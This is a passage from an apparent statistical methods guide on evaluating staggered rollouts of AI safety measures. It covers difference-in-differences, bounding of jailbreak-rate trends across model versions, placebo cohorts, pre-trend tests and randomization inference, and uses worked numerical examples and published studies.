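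All three methods give the same estimates when the data fit the assumptions perfectly, but different ones when the data are noisy. Suppose a chance event in month 2 pushed region A's rate up by 3, from 32 to 35. Callaway–Sant'Anna and Sun–Abraham both measure A's change from that month, so every effect they estimate for A is 3 too low. The imputation estimator also uses month 1, so its estimates are only 1.5 too low. In the tax rebate data, the Sun–Abraham confidence intervals were 2 to 3.5 times as wide as those from imputation.

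The extra precision depends on trends having been parallel over the whole baseline. If two regions drifted apart a year ago and have moved together since, the last month before adoption is the safer reference point. Running both imputation and Callaway–Sant'Anna is worthwhile because a large disagreement between them suggests that something odd happened in the earlier months.

### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

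Published studies of AI rollouts by region are scarce. One of the clearest is about a writing tool rather than a safety measure, but the statistical problems are the same. Change.org, a petition site, launched a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got it in October 2023. Australia got it only in late December, apparently for internal logistical reasons.

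Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the comparison group. They analysed 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool and the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked it. They left out the 26 weeks of testing in between because they could not tell which users had the tool. The three adopting countries got the tool at the same time and the analysis stops before Australia adopts it, so there are no forbidden comparisons.

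| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 110 | +54 | 47 to 60 |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | see below |

Petitions became more similar to each other and about 50% longer, but they did not win more support. Human raters gave petitions from after the launch higher marks for writing and persuasiveness, though this was a before-and-after comparison.

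Whether the tool reduced the number of signatures on petitions is much less certain. The p-value depends on which observations the analyst allows to have correlated errors. Corpus and colleagues group the data by month, which gives a p-value of 0.001. Grouped by country, the same estimate has a p-value of 0.074 and an interval from −11.6 to +1.0. They prefer months because four countries are too few for country grouping to be reliable. That is a fair objection, but the monthly figure isn't necessarily reliable either, because grouping by month would miss anything that raised or lowered Australian signatures for the whole autumn and so affected every month after the launch. The petitions number in the hundreds of thousands, but the regression uses one figure per country per week, 304 in all, and only one country supplies the comparison.

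One possible local shock is Australia's national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison, which could have changed both what Australians petitioned about and how many people signed. In another version of the analysis, which adjusts for features such as the share of new users, the outcomes move in neither direction. But the effect on length stays large and significant no matter how the researchers group the data.

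The comparison group had two other weaknesses. First, New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but Corpus and colleagues dropped them from the main analysis because their earlier trends did not match. A check that combined all three late countries into one artificial comparison gave similar results. Second, Australians were already using other AI tools. In the last full week before the tool launched there, a classifier labelled 27.7% of Australian petitions as AI-written, against 67.9% in the countries with the tool. Some of those labels are false alarms, since the classifier had also flagged 8.8% in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore measures the effect of offering this tool to people who could already use others, which is smaller than the effect of AI writing itself.

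In one robustness check, Corpus and colleagues began to lose their comparison group. When they extended the data to the end of December, the estimated effects on writing style shrank in the last two weeks and lost significance. The tool was presumably still changing American petitions as much as before, but Australians, the comparison group, had just begun to get it too.

### Bounding the effect after everyone has adopted

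Once the last region has the measure, no comparison group remains, so an evaluator who wants to keep estimating the effect must rely on an assumption instead. Assuming a range is usually easier to defend than assuming an exact value.

In months 7 and 8 of the example with A, B and C, the evaluator does not know how harm would have changed without the filter. It had fallen by 2 a month until then. Suppose the evaluator assumes that it would have kept falling by between 1 and 3 a month. Without the filter, region A's rate would have been 24 in month 6, and therefore between 18 and 22 in month 8. Its actual rate in month 8 is 14. The filter therefore removed between 4 and 8 harmful replies per 10,000, a range that includes the true figure of 6. Sampling more conversations would not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the assumption.

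#### Progress between model versions

This approach is more necessary for model versions than for regions, because every version has a release date and the data determine only the two sums of slopes described earlier. Fosse and Winship use these sums to turn a limit on one slope into limits on the others.

An invented company measures its jailbreak rate, the share of attacks that get a model to produce something it should refuse. Each version's rate rises by 3 percentage points a quarter after release. At the same age, each quarter's release has a rate 5 points lower than the previous quarter's. How much of that 5-point drop comes from the newer versions themselves?

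In the earlier notation, with α for the age slope, π for period and γ for cohort,

α + π = 3 and γ + π = −5.

If we assume that attackers as a whole never get worse at their work, π is at least 0. If we also assume that ageing never makes a version safer, α is at least 0. Since α and π add up to 3, π lies between 0 and 3. The cohort slope, γ = −5 − π, therefore lies between −8 and −5, which means that newer versions lower the jailbreak rate by 5 to 8 points a quarter.

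The measured improvement of 5 points is the bottom of the range because later versions face better attackers. If better attackers worsen scores by 3 points a quarter, a version no safer than its predecessor would have scored 3 points worse, so scoring 5 points better would take an improvement of 8 points.

The data determine curvature, which can narrow the range. Suppose the rate climbs quickly in a version's first quarter and then levels off, as attackers run out of easy weaknesses. Subtracting a straight line leaves a curve that rises by 1 point between the first two measurements, stays flat, and then falls by 1. If ageing never makes a version safer in any quarter, the age slope must be at least 1 to offset that last fall. Then π is at most 2, and the improvement is at most 7.

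| Assumptions, each added to those above | Improvement due to newer versions, in points a quarter |
|---|---|
| None | Any value |
| Attackers never get worse | At least 5 |
| Ageing does not make versions safer on average | 5 to 8 |
| Ageing does not make a version safer in any single quarter | 5 to 7 |
| New attack methods add at least 1 point a quarter | 6 to 7 |

The last row needs outside evidence. A company could get some by keeping one version unreleased. Each quarter, a new team of equally skilled testers would attack that version with the latest public methods. The public would not have learned that version's weaknesses, so any rise in its jailbreak rate would come from better methods in general, which is the period slope.

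#### When the assumptions fail

The bounds depend on assumptions that, as Fosse and Winship stress, the data cannot confirm. In this example, the assumption about ageing looks weaker, because companies patch the filters around a released version and ban the accounts of people who attack it. If that made each version 2 points safer per quarter, α would be −2, π would be 5, and the true improvement would be 10 points, above the range of 5 to 8. The lower bound of 5 would still hold, because it depends only on attackers not becoming less effective. That assumption could also fail, for instance if the police closed the main forum for sharing jailbreaks. If attackers became less effective by 1 point a quarter, the true improvement would be only 4 points.

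Fosse and Winship's study of homicide arrests among American men shows how a conclusion can depend on a single assumption. They first assume that arrests rise with age until the early twenties and fall after that. The cohort slope could then be anywhere from −1.45 to 1.43, so later generations might commit more homicides or fewer. They then also assume that arrests did not fall steadily from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This narrows the range to −1.46 to −0.72, and they conclude that later generations commit fewer homicides.

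Their other example concerns prostate cancer. They assume that the risk never falls between the ages of 40 and 85. That assumption alone implies that diagnoses rose from one generation to the next and fell over calendar time. But the data include only diagnosed cases, so if doctors test very old men less often, diagnoses could fall with age even as the disease becomes more common. Counts of AI harm also depend on detection, so an assumption that is sound for actual harm may be wrong for recorded harm.

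The bounds also apply to the combined effect of everything introduced with each release. To estimate the effect of a new filter alone, the evaluator would have to test versions with and without it.

### When trends may not have been parallel

A rollout that still has a comparison group may need bounds too, because the two groups might have drifted apart even without the measure. The estimators described so far assume parallel trends. Borusyak and colleagues leave the case of unequal trends to Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth, whose 2023 method calculates how much the trends would have to differ to overturn a result.

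In one version of the method, the evaluator measures how much the gap between the groups changed from month to month before adoption, then allows monthly changes of up to M times the largest of these after adoption. Suppose the gap between two regions never changed by more than 0.5 harmful replies per 10,000 in a month before the filter arrived. The estimated effect is −3 in the filter's fourth month, which is four months after the last month without the filter.

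| M | Largest possible drift over four months | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 to −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −5 to −1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | −6 to 0 |

The result breaks down at M = 1.5. For the filter to have had no effect, the regions would have to have drifted apart at least 1.5 times as fast after adoption as they ever had before, and in the same direction for four months in a row. The table leaves out sampling error. The full method includes it, which lowers the breakdown point.

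Another version suits groups that were already drifting steadily relative to each other. The evaluator extends the earlier drift in a straight line and allows its slope to change by a limited amount each month. If the gap between the regions had been closing by 0.5 every month before adoption, in the direction that makes the filter look good, four more months of that drift would account for 2 of the 3 replies, leaving a best estimate of −1. Letting the slope change by up to 0.1 a month could move that estimate by up to 1 in either direction over four months (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4), so the range becomes −2 to 0. The original estimate of −3 looked fairly robust to irregular drift but is fragile to steady drift, so the evaluator should look at the pattern before adoption and not only at its largest jump.

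Past drift can be a misleading yardstick. A region with two baseline months has only one monthly change, which may be tiny by chance. A long, noisy baseline may include a large change caused only by small samples. Past drift also can't reveal a shock that arrives with the measure, such as a second safeguard launched in the same week. The evaluator should choose M before seeing the results, based on knowledge of the regions.

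Fosse and Winship point out that bounding and sensitivity analysis are essentially the same exercise run in opposite directions. Bounding starts with weak assumptions and adds stronger ones until the range is narrow enough to be useful, while sensitivity analysis starts with a single estimate and relaxes the assumptions behind it until the conclusion fails.

### Reporting a range

A good report of bounds lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. For the jailbreak example it could run like this:

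> Each version's jailbreak rate rose by 3 points a quarter after release. At the same age, each version's rate was 5 points lower than that of the version released a quarter earlier. If attackers did not get worse over the study, each quarter's new version cut the rate by at least 5 points. If, in addition, ageing did not make versions safer, the cut was at most 8 points. We patched two versions after release, which may have made them safer as they aged, so the cut could be larger than 8 points.

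Each assumption appears next to the number that depends on it, along with any known reason to doubt it.

The ends of the range need margins of error. Fosse and Winship warn that bounds that ignore sampling error are too narrow, and they recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. As a rough guide, suppose each measured trend in the jailbreak example has a margin of 1 point and the two errors are independent. The lower end moves from 5 to 4 because it depends on one trend, and the upper end moves from 8 to about 9.4 because it depends on both.

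Nothing in the data makes the midpoint of the range, 6.5 points, more likely than 5 or 8. Fosse and Winship's own charts include a dashed line halfway between the bounds, which a reader could easily mistake for the best estimate. A company that has to plan around one number should use the bound that would do the most damage if true, which for a safety claim is normally the smallest improvement.

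## Building and checking placebo cohorts

An evaluator can check the method behind an estimate or range by applying it to a placebo cohort, where the true effect must be zero. Each kind of placebo can expose only some errors, so the evaluator should choose one that can detect the error most likely in the study.

### A region that never had the filter

Region D never had the filter, so it can serve as a placebo cohort with a false adoption date of month 5. Its harm rate averages 43 in months 1–4 and 35 in months 5–8, so a before-and-after analysis would give an estimated drop of 8. That is as large as the drops in A, B and C, so the method fails the placebo check.

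Difference-in-differences passes the placebo check. Average harm falls by 6 between months 1–4 and months 5–6 in D and also in C, which has no filter yet, so the placebo effect is zero.

The pass covers only the first two months after the false date, because C adopts in month 7. It also compares D with C, whereas the real study will use D as the comparison for A, so an error caused by D would have the opposite sign there. Suppose D's harm had dropped by an extra 3 from month 5 for some local reason. The placebo estimate would be −3. In the real study, subtracting D's larger fall from A's would give +3, so a useless filter would appear to add harm. Subtracting the placebo error to correct A's estimate would give 3 − (−3) = 6, doubling the mistake.

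### A region that gets the filter later

The evaluator can also give a false early date to a region that adopts later. For example, the evaluator assigns C a date of month 4 and deletes months 7 and 8, when C really has the filter. C's average falls from 40 in months 1–3 to 34 in months 4–6. D's also falls by 6, from 44 to 38, so the placebo effect is again zero.

This placebo tests the trend in a region whose effect the study later estimates. It can also detect anticipation. If an apparent effect appears only in month 6, C's operators may have switched the filter on early. If the effect grows steadily from month 4, C and D were probably on different trends.

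Estimating a separate placebo effect for every month before adoption gives the usual test of pre-adoption trends, or "pre-trends". What a failed test means depends on which parallel-trends assumption the study makes. Borusyak and colleagues assume parallel trends over the whole study, partly because the data can then contradict the assumption. Other evaluators assume only that trends are parallel from the last month before adoption onwards. An earlier divergence doesn't contradict this weaker assumption, and *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020) classes such a divergence as indirect, placebo-type evidence.

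### A re-release with no safety change

Model versions have no period before release, so a placebo for them has to be another release. A company might move a model to faster chips and give it a new version number without changing the weights, filters or hidden instructions. The evaluator then compares the two versions exactly as in the study of a real safety update.

Suppose the rate of harm fell from 10 per 10,000 conversations in the last month of an old version to 7 in the first month of its safer successor. Suppose also that the rate had fallen from 10 to 8.5 at an earlier re-release with no safety change. Release itself might then account for half of the later drop, possibly because attackers' scripts request the old version by name and take a few weeks to be rewritten, so the new version gets fewer attacks at first.

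Before relying on a re-release, the evaluator should run both versions on the same prompts on the same day to check that nothing relevant changed. A company can also run an A/A test, which assigns users at random to two copies of one model. This checks the assignment and the counting, but it can't reproduce the publicity around a launch.

### An outcome the measure cannot affect

The last kind of placebo keeps the real region and date but changes the outcome. Suppose a filter blocks only replies about self-harm, and one grading program counts both harmful self-harm replies and hateful replies. After the filter arrives, harmful self-harm replies fall from 20 to 18 per 10,000, and hateful replies fall from 10 to 9. Both fell by 10%, so the fall in self-harm replies may be due to the grader becoming more lenient rather than to the filter.

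Epidemiologists call this a negative control. Marc Lipsitch and two co-authors popularised the term in their field in 2010, borrowing the idea from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. A flu vaccine, for example, shouldn't prevent injuries. If vaccinated people have fewer injuries, they were probably already healthier or more careful, which casts doubt on the vaccine's apparent effect on flu deaths.

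*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions in Lipsitch's definition of a negative control outcome. The measure must not affect the control outcome, and the control must share the sources of bias that threaten the main result. For a self-harm filter, billing complaints would meet the first condition but not the second, because a more lenient grader wouldn't change them. Hate speech meets the second condition, but it would fail the first if the filter annoyed abusive users into leaving.

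Researchers often skip the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the main result's biases. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that even a well-chosen control can mislead. It may pass because two opposite biases cancel, or fail because of an error that affects only the control.

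### Invented laws and false positives

One placebo can pass or fail by luck. Running hundreds shows how often a method finds effects that aren't there, and the classic demonstration comes from Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*

In "How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?" (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used survey data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. They randomly chose a year between 1985 and 1995 and 25 of the 50 states, then analysed the data as if those states had passed a law that year. They repeated this for at least 200 made-up laws. With correct margins of error, about 5% of the laws should have appeared to have a statistically significant effect on wages. With the simplest margins of error, 67.5% did. Allowing for shocks shared by women in the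 same state and year reduced the figure only to about 44%.

The remaining problem was persistence. A state with unusually high wages in one year tends to have them the next year too, and a law stays in force once passed. Twenty-one years of data therefore contain much less than 21 years of independent evidence. When Bertrand and colleagues invented laws that switched on and off in ten random years, the false-positive rate fell to 5%. To rule out the possibility that their invented laws had coincided with real ones, they also tested simulated wages with strong persistence and no real laws, and still found effects 37% of the time.

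About 90% of the false effects were between 1% and 3% of wages, a range economists would have found believable. Only five of the 65 published papers exposed to the problem had tried to correct for it.

Region D showed that one method is wrong on average, and the invented laws showed that another is right on average but gives far too small a margin of error. Harm rates may well persist as wages do, since a group of attackers can keep one region's rate high for months. This problem made the p-value for signatures in the earlier petition study depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the data. Bertrand and colleagues found that averaging each state's years into one "before" and one "after" figure works even with about ten states, provided the test accounts for the small number of states. Letting errors correlate freely within each state works well with 50 states but less well with few.

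They also added a known effect to the data to see whether the method would find it. Evaluators should do the same, because a method that always gives an estimate of zero would pass every placebo test. For example, subtracting 3 from region D's harm in months 5 and 6 should produce an estimate of −3.

### Placebo units in synthetic controls

Another line of placebo work began with the synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003 to study a single treated region. The method compares that region with a weighted average of untreated regions, with weights chosen so that the two match closely before adoption. In 2010 Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied it to California's tobacco-control programme. They then repeated the analysis for each of 38 other states as if that state had introduced the programme, to see whether the gap between a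 state and its weighted average could be as large as California's without the programme.

Evaluators should compare the gap between a placebo region and its weighted average after the false date with the gap before it, because the two may not match even before that date. Region D has the highest harm rate, so no weighted average of the other regions can match it. The closest match is region C alone, which is 4 lower in every month, so a gap of 4 after the false date would not indicate an effect. Evaluators can also remove this gap by adding a constant to the weighted average, as *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (Imbens and Viviano, 2023) does.

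Placebos are still necessary with more complex methods. In *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, Coglianese and Fang (2026) ran more than 134,000 placebo studies with 13 estimators. Each study took a random American state and date, such as Nebraska in October 1998, and estimated the effect of a fictitious event on an outcome such as unemployment or house prices. No estimator was best in every case. Synthetic controls and related methods sometimes did much better than ordinary two-way regression and sometimes did worse, perhaps because flexible weights can fit chance movements as well as real ones.

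The size of the error depended on the state at least as much as on the estimator. Placebo estimates varied less for large, diverse states such as Texas and Ohio than for unusual ones such as Alaska and Nevada. An evaluator who tests a method on a company's largest market may therefore underestimate its error in a small, unusual one. *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small* (Hagemann, 2017) turns such placebo estimates into a formal test that needs only a few regions. The next section explains how to get p-values this way.

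### Adoption after a spike

Coglianese and Fang chose their dates at random, but governments and companies often adopt a safety measure because harm has just spiked. If the spike would have passed anyway, the measure will appear to have caused the recovery.

Suppose three new regions, E, F and G, normally have 40 harmful replies per 10,000. In month 4 a local incident raises E's rate to 52. E adopts a useless filter in month 5, and its rate returns to 40. F had a similar spike in month 2 but did nothing, and G stays at 40 throughout. The evaluator compares the month of adoption with the month before, using G as the control.

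| Analysis | Change in the region | Change in G | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, real date of month 5 | 52 to 40 | 40 to 40 | −12 |
| F, false date of month 5 | 40 to 40 | 40 to 40 | 0 |
| F, false date of month 3 | 52 to 40 | 40 to 40 | −12 |

The placebo in the second row passes because F's false date doesn't follow a spike. The placebo in the third row reveals the error because its false date comes after a spike, like E's real adoption date. If regions adopt after bad months, placebo dates should also follow bad months.

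A longer baseline reduces the error but doesn't remove it. E averages 43 over months 1–4, so the apparent effect shrinks to −3. Leaving out month 4 would give the right answer here, but not if part of the rise had been permanent.

Imbens and Viviano distinguish what determines when a measure is adopted from what determines where. If a worldwide surge in attacks prompts one region to adopt, the comparison regions face the surge too, so a synthetic control can account for it. A temporary spike confined to the adopting region is harder to handle, because they assume that such shocks are unrelated to adoption.

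### Trends and cycles that placebos leave open

Pre-adoption placebos can't reveal every trend when all regions eventually adopt. Suppose the example includes only A, B and C, and there is no calendar trend. Instead, the operators in each region tighten their safeguards as the deadline approaches and continue afterwards, which removes 2 harmful replies a month. The data would look exactly as in the original example, where harm falls by 2 a month everywhere on its own. An evaluator who includes every pre-adoption term and sets two of them to zero would get a flat line at zero and conclude that there was no anticipation.

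The test passes because the region and month constants absorb the straight line, as in the earlier event-study example. Without a never-treated region, the evaluator would need records of what the operators changed before the deadline.

A control that identifies the linear slope can still miss cycles. Okubo considers survey questions about unchanging facts, which each person answers once, on joining the survey. Earlier interviews couldn't have influenced those answers, so differences between the groups help to identify cohort effects. For AI, a company could run a fixed set of prompts through every model version on its release day. Those results can't reflect ageing in use, so they could be used to estimate the cohort slope. The age and period slopes could then be calculated from the two sums the data identify.

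But when release dates are regular, as in the earlier schedule of January, May and September, the release-day test can't rule out repeating patterns in the age and period effects, because those patterns don't change the cohort effects. By Okubo's Proposition 2, the control would identify the effect of age four and eight months after release, but not in the months between. To identify the effect in those months, the company would need less regular release dates, or a good reason to believe that harm stops changing with age after some point.

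Even the part that the control identifies depends on how differences on the test prompts translate into differences in harm during use. Okubo recommends showing the results for a range of plausible conversion factors between the two. If the evaluator can't defend a range, the control is useful only for checking whether the cohorts are comparable.

### Why passing a trend test can make things worse

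Many evaluators run a pre-trend test, find no significant difference and carry on as if trends were parallel. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examined this practice using 12 papers with suitable data and methods, drawn from 70 in three leading economics journals. For each, Roth calculated how steep a difference in trends would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. In several papers, a difference that steep would have produced a bias about as large as the published effect, and in some an even larger one.

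Roth illustrates the weakness of the pre-trend test with one month on each side of a baseline month. If a steady drift moves the outcome by the same amount before and after the baseline, the test is no more likely to detect the drift than the main analysis is to show a false effect. A drift that the test detects half the time will also produce a false effect half the time. Adding months after adoption makes the problem worse because the bias from the drift keeps growing, but adding months before adoption helps if the drift had already begun.

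Tests can also miss drift in larger simulations. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a test with a sample of 1,000 detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period only 63% of the time.

Selecting studies because they passed a pre-trend test can add a further bias. Suppose the filter has no effect, but harm in the adopting region falls by 1 a month relative to the comparison region. The evaluator measures the gap between the regions two months before adoption, one month before and in the month of adoption, and uses the middle month as the baseline. Suppose also that chance errors in the three months are independent and just large enough that the test detects the drift only half the time.

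| | Average apparent effect | Chance of a "significant" effect |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −1.0 | 50% |
| Studies that pass the pre-trend test | −1.2 | 67% |
| Studies that fail it | −0.8 | 33% |

A study that passes the check is twice as likely to report a false effect as one that fails. Studies tend to pass when harm in the baseline month is too high by chance, because this hides the fall from the month before. It also exaggerates the fall to the month after.

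Roth found that, in most of the 12 papers, the bias would be larger when estimates were selected for passing a pre-trends test. This selection could roughly double the bias in the first period after adoption. He also proves that, under certain conditions, selection always increases the bias when the difference in trends keeps growing in one direction. In other cases it can reduce the bias, so a journal that rejects papers with visible pre-trends may publish better or worse estimates. His sample includes only published papers, which may have passed partly because their tests were weak.

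Borusyak and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They test for trends using only observations without the measure, then estimate the effect by imputation. If errors are independent and equally variable, passing their test doesn't bias the estimate. Harm rates that persist from month to month would violate the independence condition.

Another remedy is to ask for evidence that the trends are close. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) does this with an equivalence test, for which the evaluator first sets the largest difference they will tolerate. Suppose the limit is 0.3 replies a month, and the estimated difference is 0.2, with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The study passes the ordinary test because the interval includes zero, but it fails the equivalence test because the interval extends beyond 0.3. A small study can therefore no longer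 pass just because its estimate is noisy.

Tests of the months before adoption cannot rule out a problem that starts at adoption, such as a second safeguard launched in the same week. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) makes the same point about equivalence tests.

### Choosing placebos in advance

An evaluator who has seen the outcomes can usually find a placebo cohort that passes. Evaluators should therefore choose the cohort in the study plan, before anyone looks at the harm data.

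1. Name the error each placebo should expose and the direction in which it would push the result. "Checks robustness" is too vague.
2. Explain why the measure cannot affect the placebo, and why the suspected error would.
3. Set a rule for the false dates that resembles the reason for the real ones. Use every region and date that fits the rule, and report them all.
4. Remove any data in which the measure was really present.
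5. Use the estimator, baseline and grouping of errors planned for the main analysis. A placebo run with different settings tests a different method.
6. Decide how large an error would matter. If the expected effect is −3, a placebo estimate of 0.5 with a margin of error of 4 is useless, because it can't rule out an error as large as the whole effect.
7. Plant an effect of the expected size in the placebo data and check that the analysis finds it.
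8. Rank the placebos by how well they meet the conditions. Bots and colleagues mention this as a way to interpret conflicting results, since averaging two placebos with opposite errors can suggest that there is no bias at all.

### What to do when a placebo fails

When a placebo cohort fails, the evaluator should first look for the cause. The grader may have changed, the records may contain a wrong date, or the measure may have reached the placebo region after all. In the last case the placebo was invalid, and the evaluator should publish the evidence for that along with the original result. Placebos can also fail by chance. With 20 independent placebos, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail even if the method is sound.

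If the failure seems real, trying other regions or estimators until one passes would repeat the selection problem that Roth describes. The evaluator can use a fallback method named in the plan, as long as they report both results.

Subtracting the placebo estimate from the main estimate is rarely safe, because it assumes that the same bias affects both equally and in the same direction. It went badly wrong in Region D. Reporting a range is easier to defend. Suppose the main estimate is −3 and the placebo estimate is −2. If the bias in the main estimate is at most 2 in either direction, the true effect lies between −5 and −1, before allowing for sampling error. If the placebo estimate had been −4, the range would run from −7 to +1, and the evaluator could no longer claim that the filter reduced harm.

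## Randomization tests with few regions or model versions

Even if every placebo test passes, an evaluator still has to work out how easily chance could have produced the estimate. With few regions, the usual standard errors can be badly wrong. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations of a treatment with no effect, using 100 untreated units. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% with five. A single treated unit fits its own average perfectly, so the formula counts its noise as zero. Adding untreated units doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from having few treated units.

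If a company drew lots to set its rollout order, the evaluator can run a randomization test by working out what the other possible draws would have shown. This test doesn't need standard errors.

### How the test works

Suppose the company draws lots to decide the order in which regions A, B and C get the filter, with one region starting in each of months 3, 5 and 7. The draw gives the order A, B, C. As before, harmful replies fall by 2 per 10,000 each month in every region, but this time the filter works and removes a further 3 per 10,000 from its first month onward.

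1. Before seeing any outcomes, the evaluator chooses a statistic, a single number that measures the effect. Here it is each region's average harm before the filter minus its average with the filter, averaged over the three regions.
2. The evaluator lists every order the lottery could have produced.
3. The evaluator assumes that the filter has no effect on any region in any month, which statisticians call the sharp null hypothesis. Each region would then have had the same harm rates under any order, so the evaluator can keep the recorded rates and move only the adoption dates.
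4. The evaluator recomputes the statistic for every order on the list.
5. The p-value is the share of orders, including the actual one, that give a drop at least as large as the actual drop.

| Month 3 | Month 5 | Month 7 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | **B** | **C** | **11.0** |
| A | C | B | 10.2 |
| B | A | C | 10.2 |
| C | B | A | 9.7 |
| B | C | A | 9.5 |
| C | A | B | 9.5 |

The actual order gives the largest drop, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.167, the smallest possible value with this randomization. A filter that removed 10 replies instead of 3 would have the same p-value, because the p-value depends only on how the drop ranks.

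The calendar trend adds 8 to the drop in every row, as it did in the earlier before-and-after comparisons, so it can't make the drop for the actual order larger than the others. If the filter did nothing, all six rows would show a drop of 8 and the p-value would be 1.

The test doesn't assume parallel trends, and it is valid however long a spike in harm lasts. Whatever the harm rates look like, a filter that changes nothing has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. But a small p-value shows only that the filter changed something. If attackers blocked in A moved to C, the p-value could be small even though total harm stayed the same.

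### Counting the orders

The actual order is always on the list, so the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of equally likely orders.

| Lottery | Possible orders | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three regions, three fixed dates | 6 | 0.167 |
| Four regions, three fixed dates, one region never adopts | 24 | 0.042 |
| Three regions, each drawing one of six months independently | 216 | 0.005 |
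| Six regions, six fixed dates | 720 | 0.0014 |
| Eleven regions, five fixed dates (groups of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2) | 415,800 | 0.000002 |

Region D raises the number of possible orders from 6 to 24 only if it took part in the lottery. If the company had already decided that D would never get the filter, D is still useful for comparison, but the number stays at 6. Regions that share a date also reduce the number, because swapping them leaves the schedule unchanged. Four regions with two on the same date have 12 possible orders instead of 24.

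These p-values are one-sided, so they test only for reductions in harm. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the filter makes things worse would normally double them. With four regions, the smallest possible p-value is then 0.083, which is above the usual 5% level.

Independent draws give many more possible orders, but two regions may draw the same month, or all three may draw early months and leave no comparison group. The company can exclude such draws by a rule set in advance, as long as the evaluator also removes them from the list of possible orders. Requiring three different months leaves 120 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008.

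Medical trials often randomise only a few clusters, such as hospitals. Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, cites a review of 160 stepped-wedge trials in which the median trial randomised 11 clusters to five start dates. Another 61 trials from the same period had only two to six clusters.

When there are few possible rollout orders, *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) smooths the distribution of recomputed statistics, so the p-value reflects how far the actual result is from the others as well as its rank. This can make the p-value less coarse, but it then depends on the smoothing method as well as the lottery.

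### A hospital trial with 720 orders

In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) reanalysed part of a trial at a Melbourne hospital. Six wards stopped providing weekend physiotherapy and other allied health services, one ward a month in random order. Zhang and Zhao tested whether this lengthened patients' stays by shuffling the order of the wards, as in the example above. For comparison, they also shuffled individual patients' months and wards, which the trial had not randomised.

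| What the analyst shuffles | p-value, no adjustment | Adjusted for ward | Adjusted for ward and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which wards lost the service | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Month of each patient's stay | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Ward of each patient | under 0.0001 | 0.005 | under 0.0001 |

Only the test in the first row relies on the real lottery. Shuffling months assumes that winter patients are like summer patients, and shuffling wards assumes that wards with different specialties treat similar people. Both assumptions are doubtful. Shuffling wards gave a 90% interval for the effect of 0.30 to 0.42 on a logarithmic scale without adjustment, and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward. These intervals don't overlap, which suggests a problem.

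All three p-values in the first row are valid, but the adjusted statistics detect the effect better. Without adjustment, 60 of the 720 orders gave a result at least as large as the real one. Removing the permanent differences between wards cut that to 3. An evaluator of a safety measure can therefore use the imputation estimator as the statistic. If the estimator's assumptions fail, the test may miss a real effect, but a measure with no effect is no more likely to pass.

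### How large the effect is, and how widespread

Rejecting the hypothesis that a filter had no effect anywhere doesn't show that the filter is worth having, because it may have worked in only one region for one month. Chen therefore tests two more informative hypotheses.

A bounded hypothesis sets a limit on the effect, for example that the filter never removes more than 2 replies per 10,000 in any region in any month. The evaluator adds 2 back to the rate for every month with the filter and repeats the test. If the p-value is still small, the filter must have removed more than 2 per 10,000 in at least one region in at least one month.

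A quantile hypothesis allows some exceptions. An example is the hypothesis that the filter removes more than 2 in at most five region-months. The evaluator doesn't know which five, so Chen's method uses the choice that makes the p-value largest. If that p-value is small, the filter removed more than 2 in at least six region-months.

Chen applied both tests to a study of eight children with autism whose parents learned a method for encouraging speech. The researchers had staggered the start dates but not randomised them, so Chen's analysis only illustrates what the tests would have shown if the dates had been random. The test of no effect gave a p-value below 0.0001. With 95% confidence, the largest effect on any child in any session was an increase of at least about 20 percentage points in the share of short intervals in which the child vocalised. There was weaker evidence that the benefit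 was widespread. Among the 72 sessions that could have fallen before or after a child's start date, at least 14 showed a positive effect and at least 5 showed an effect above 10 points.

Both tests assume that the effect in a given month doesn't depend on how long the unit has had the treatment, which would be false if attackers adapted to the filter over time. When Chen let children's results shift by up to 5 points with the start date, the lower limit on the largest effect fell from about 20 points to below 6. The basic test of no effect doesn't need this assumption, because if a filter never has an effect, the time since it was introduced makes no difference.

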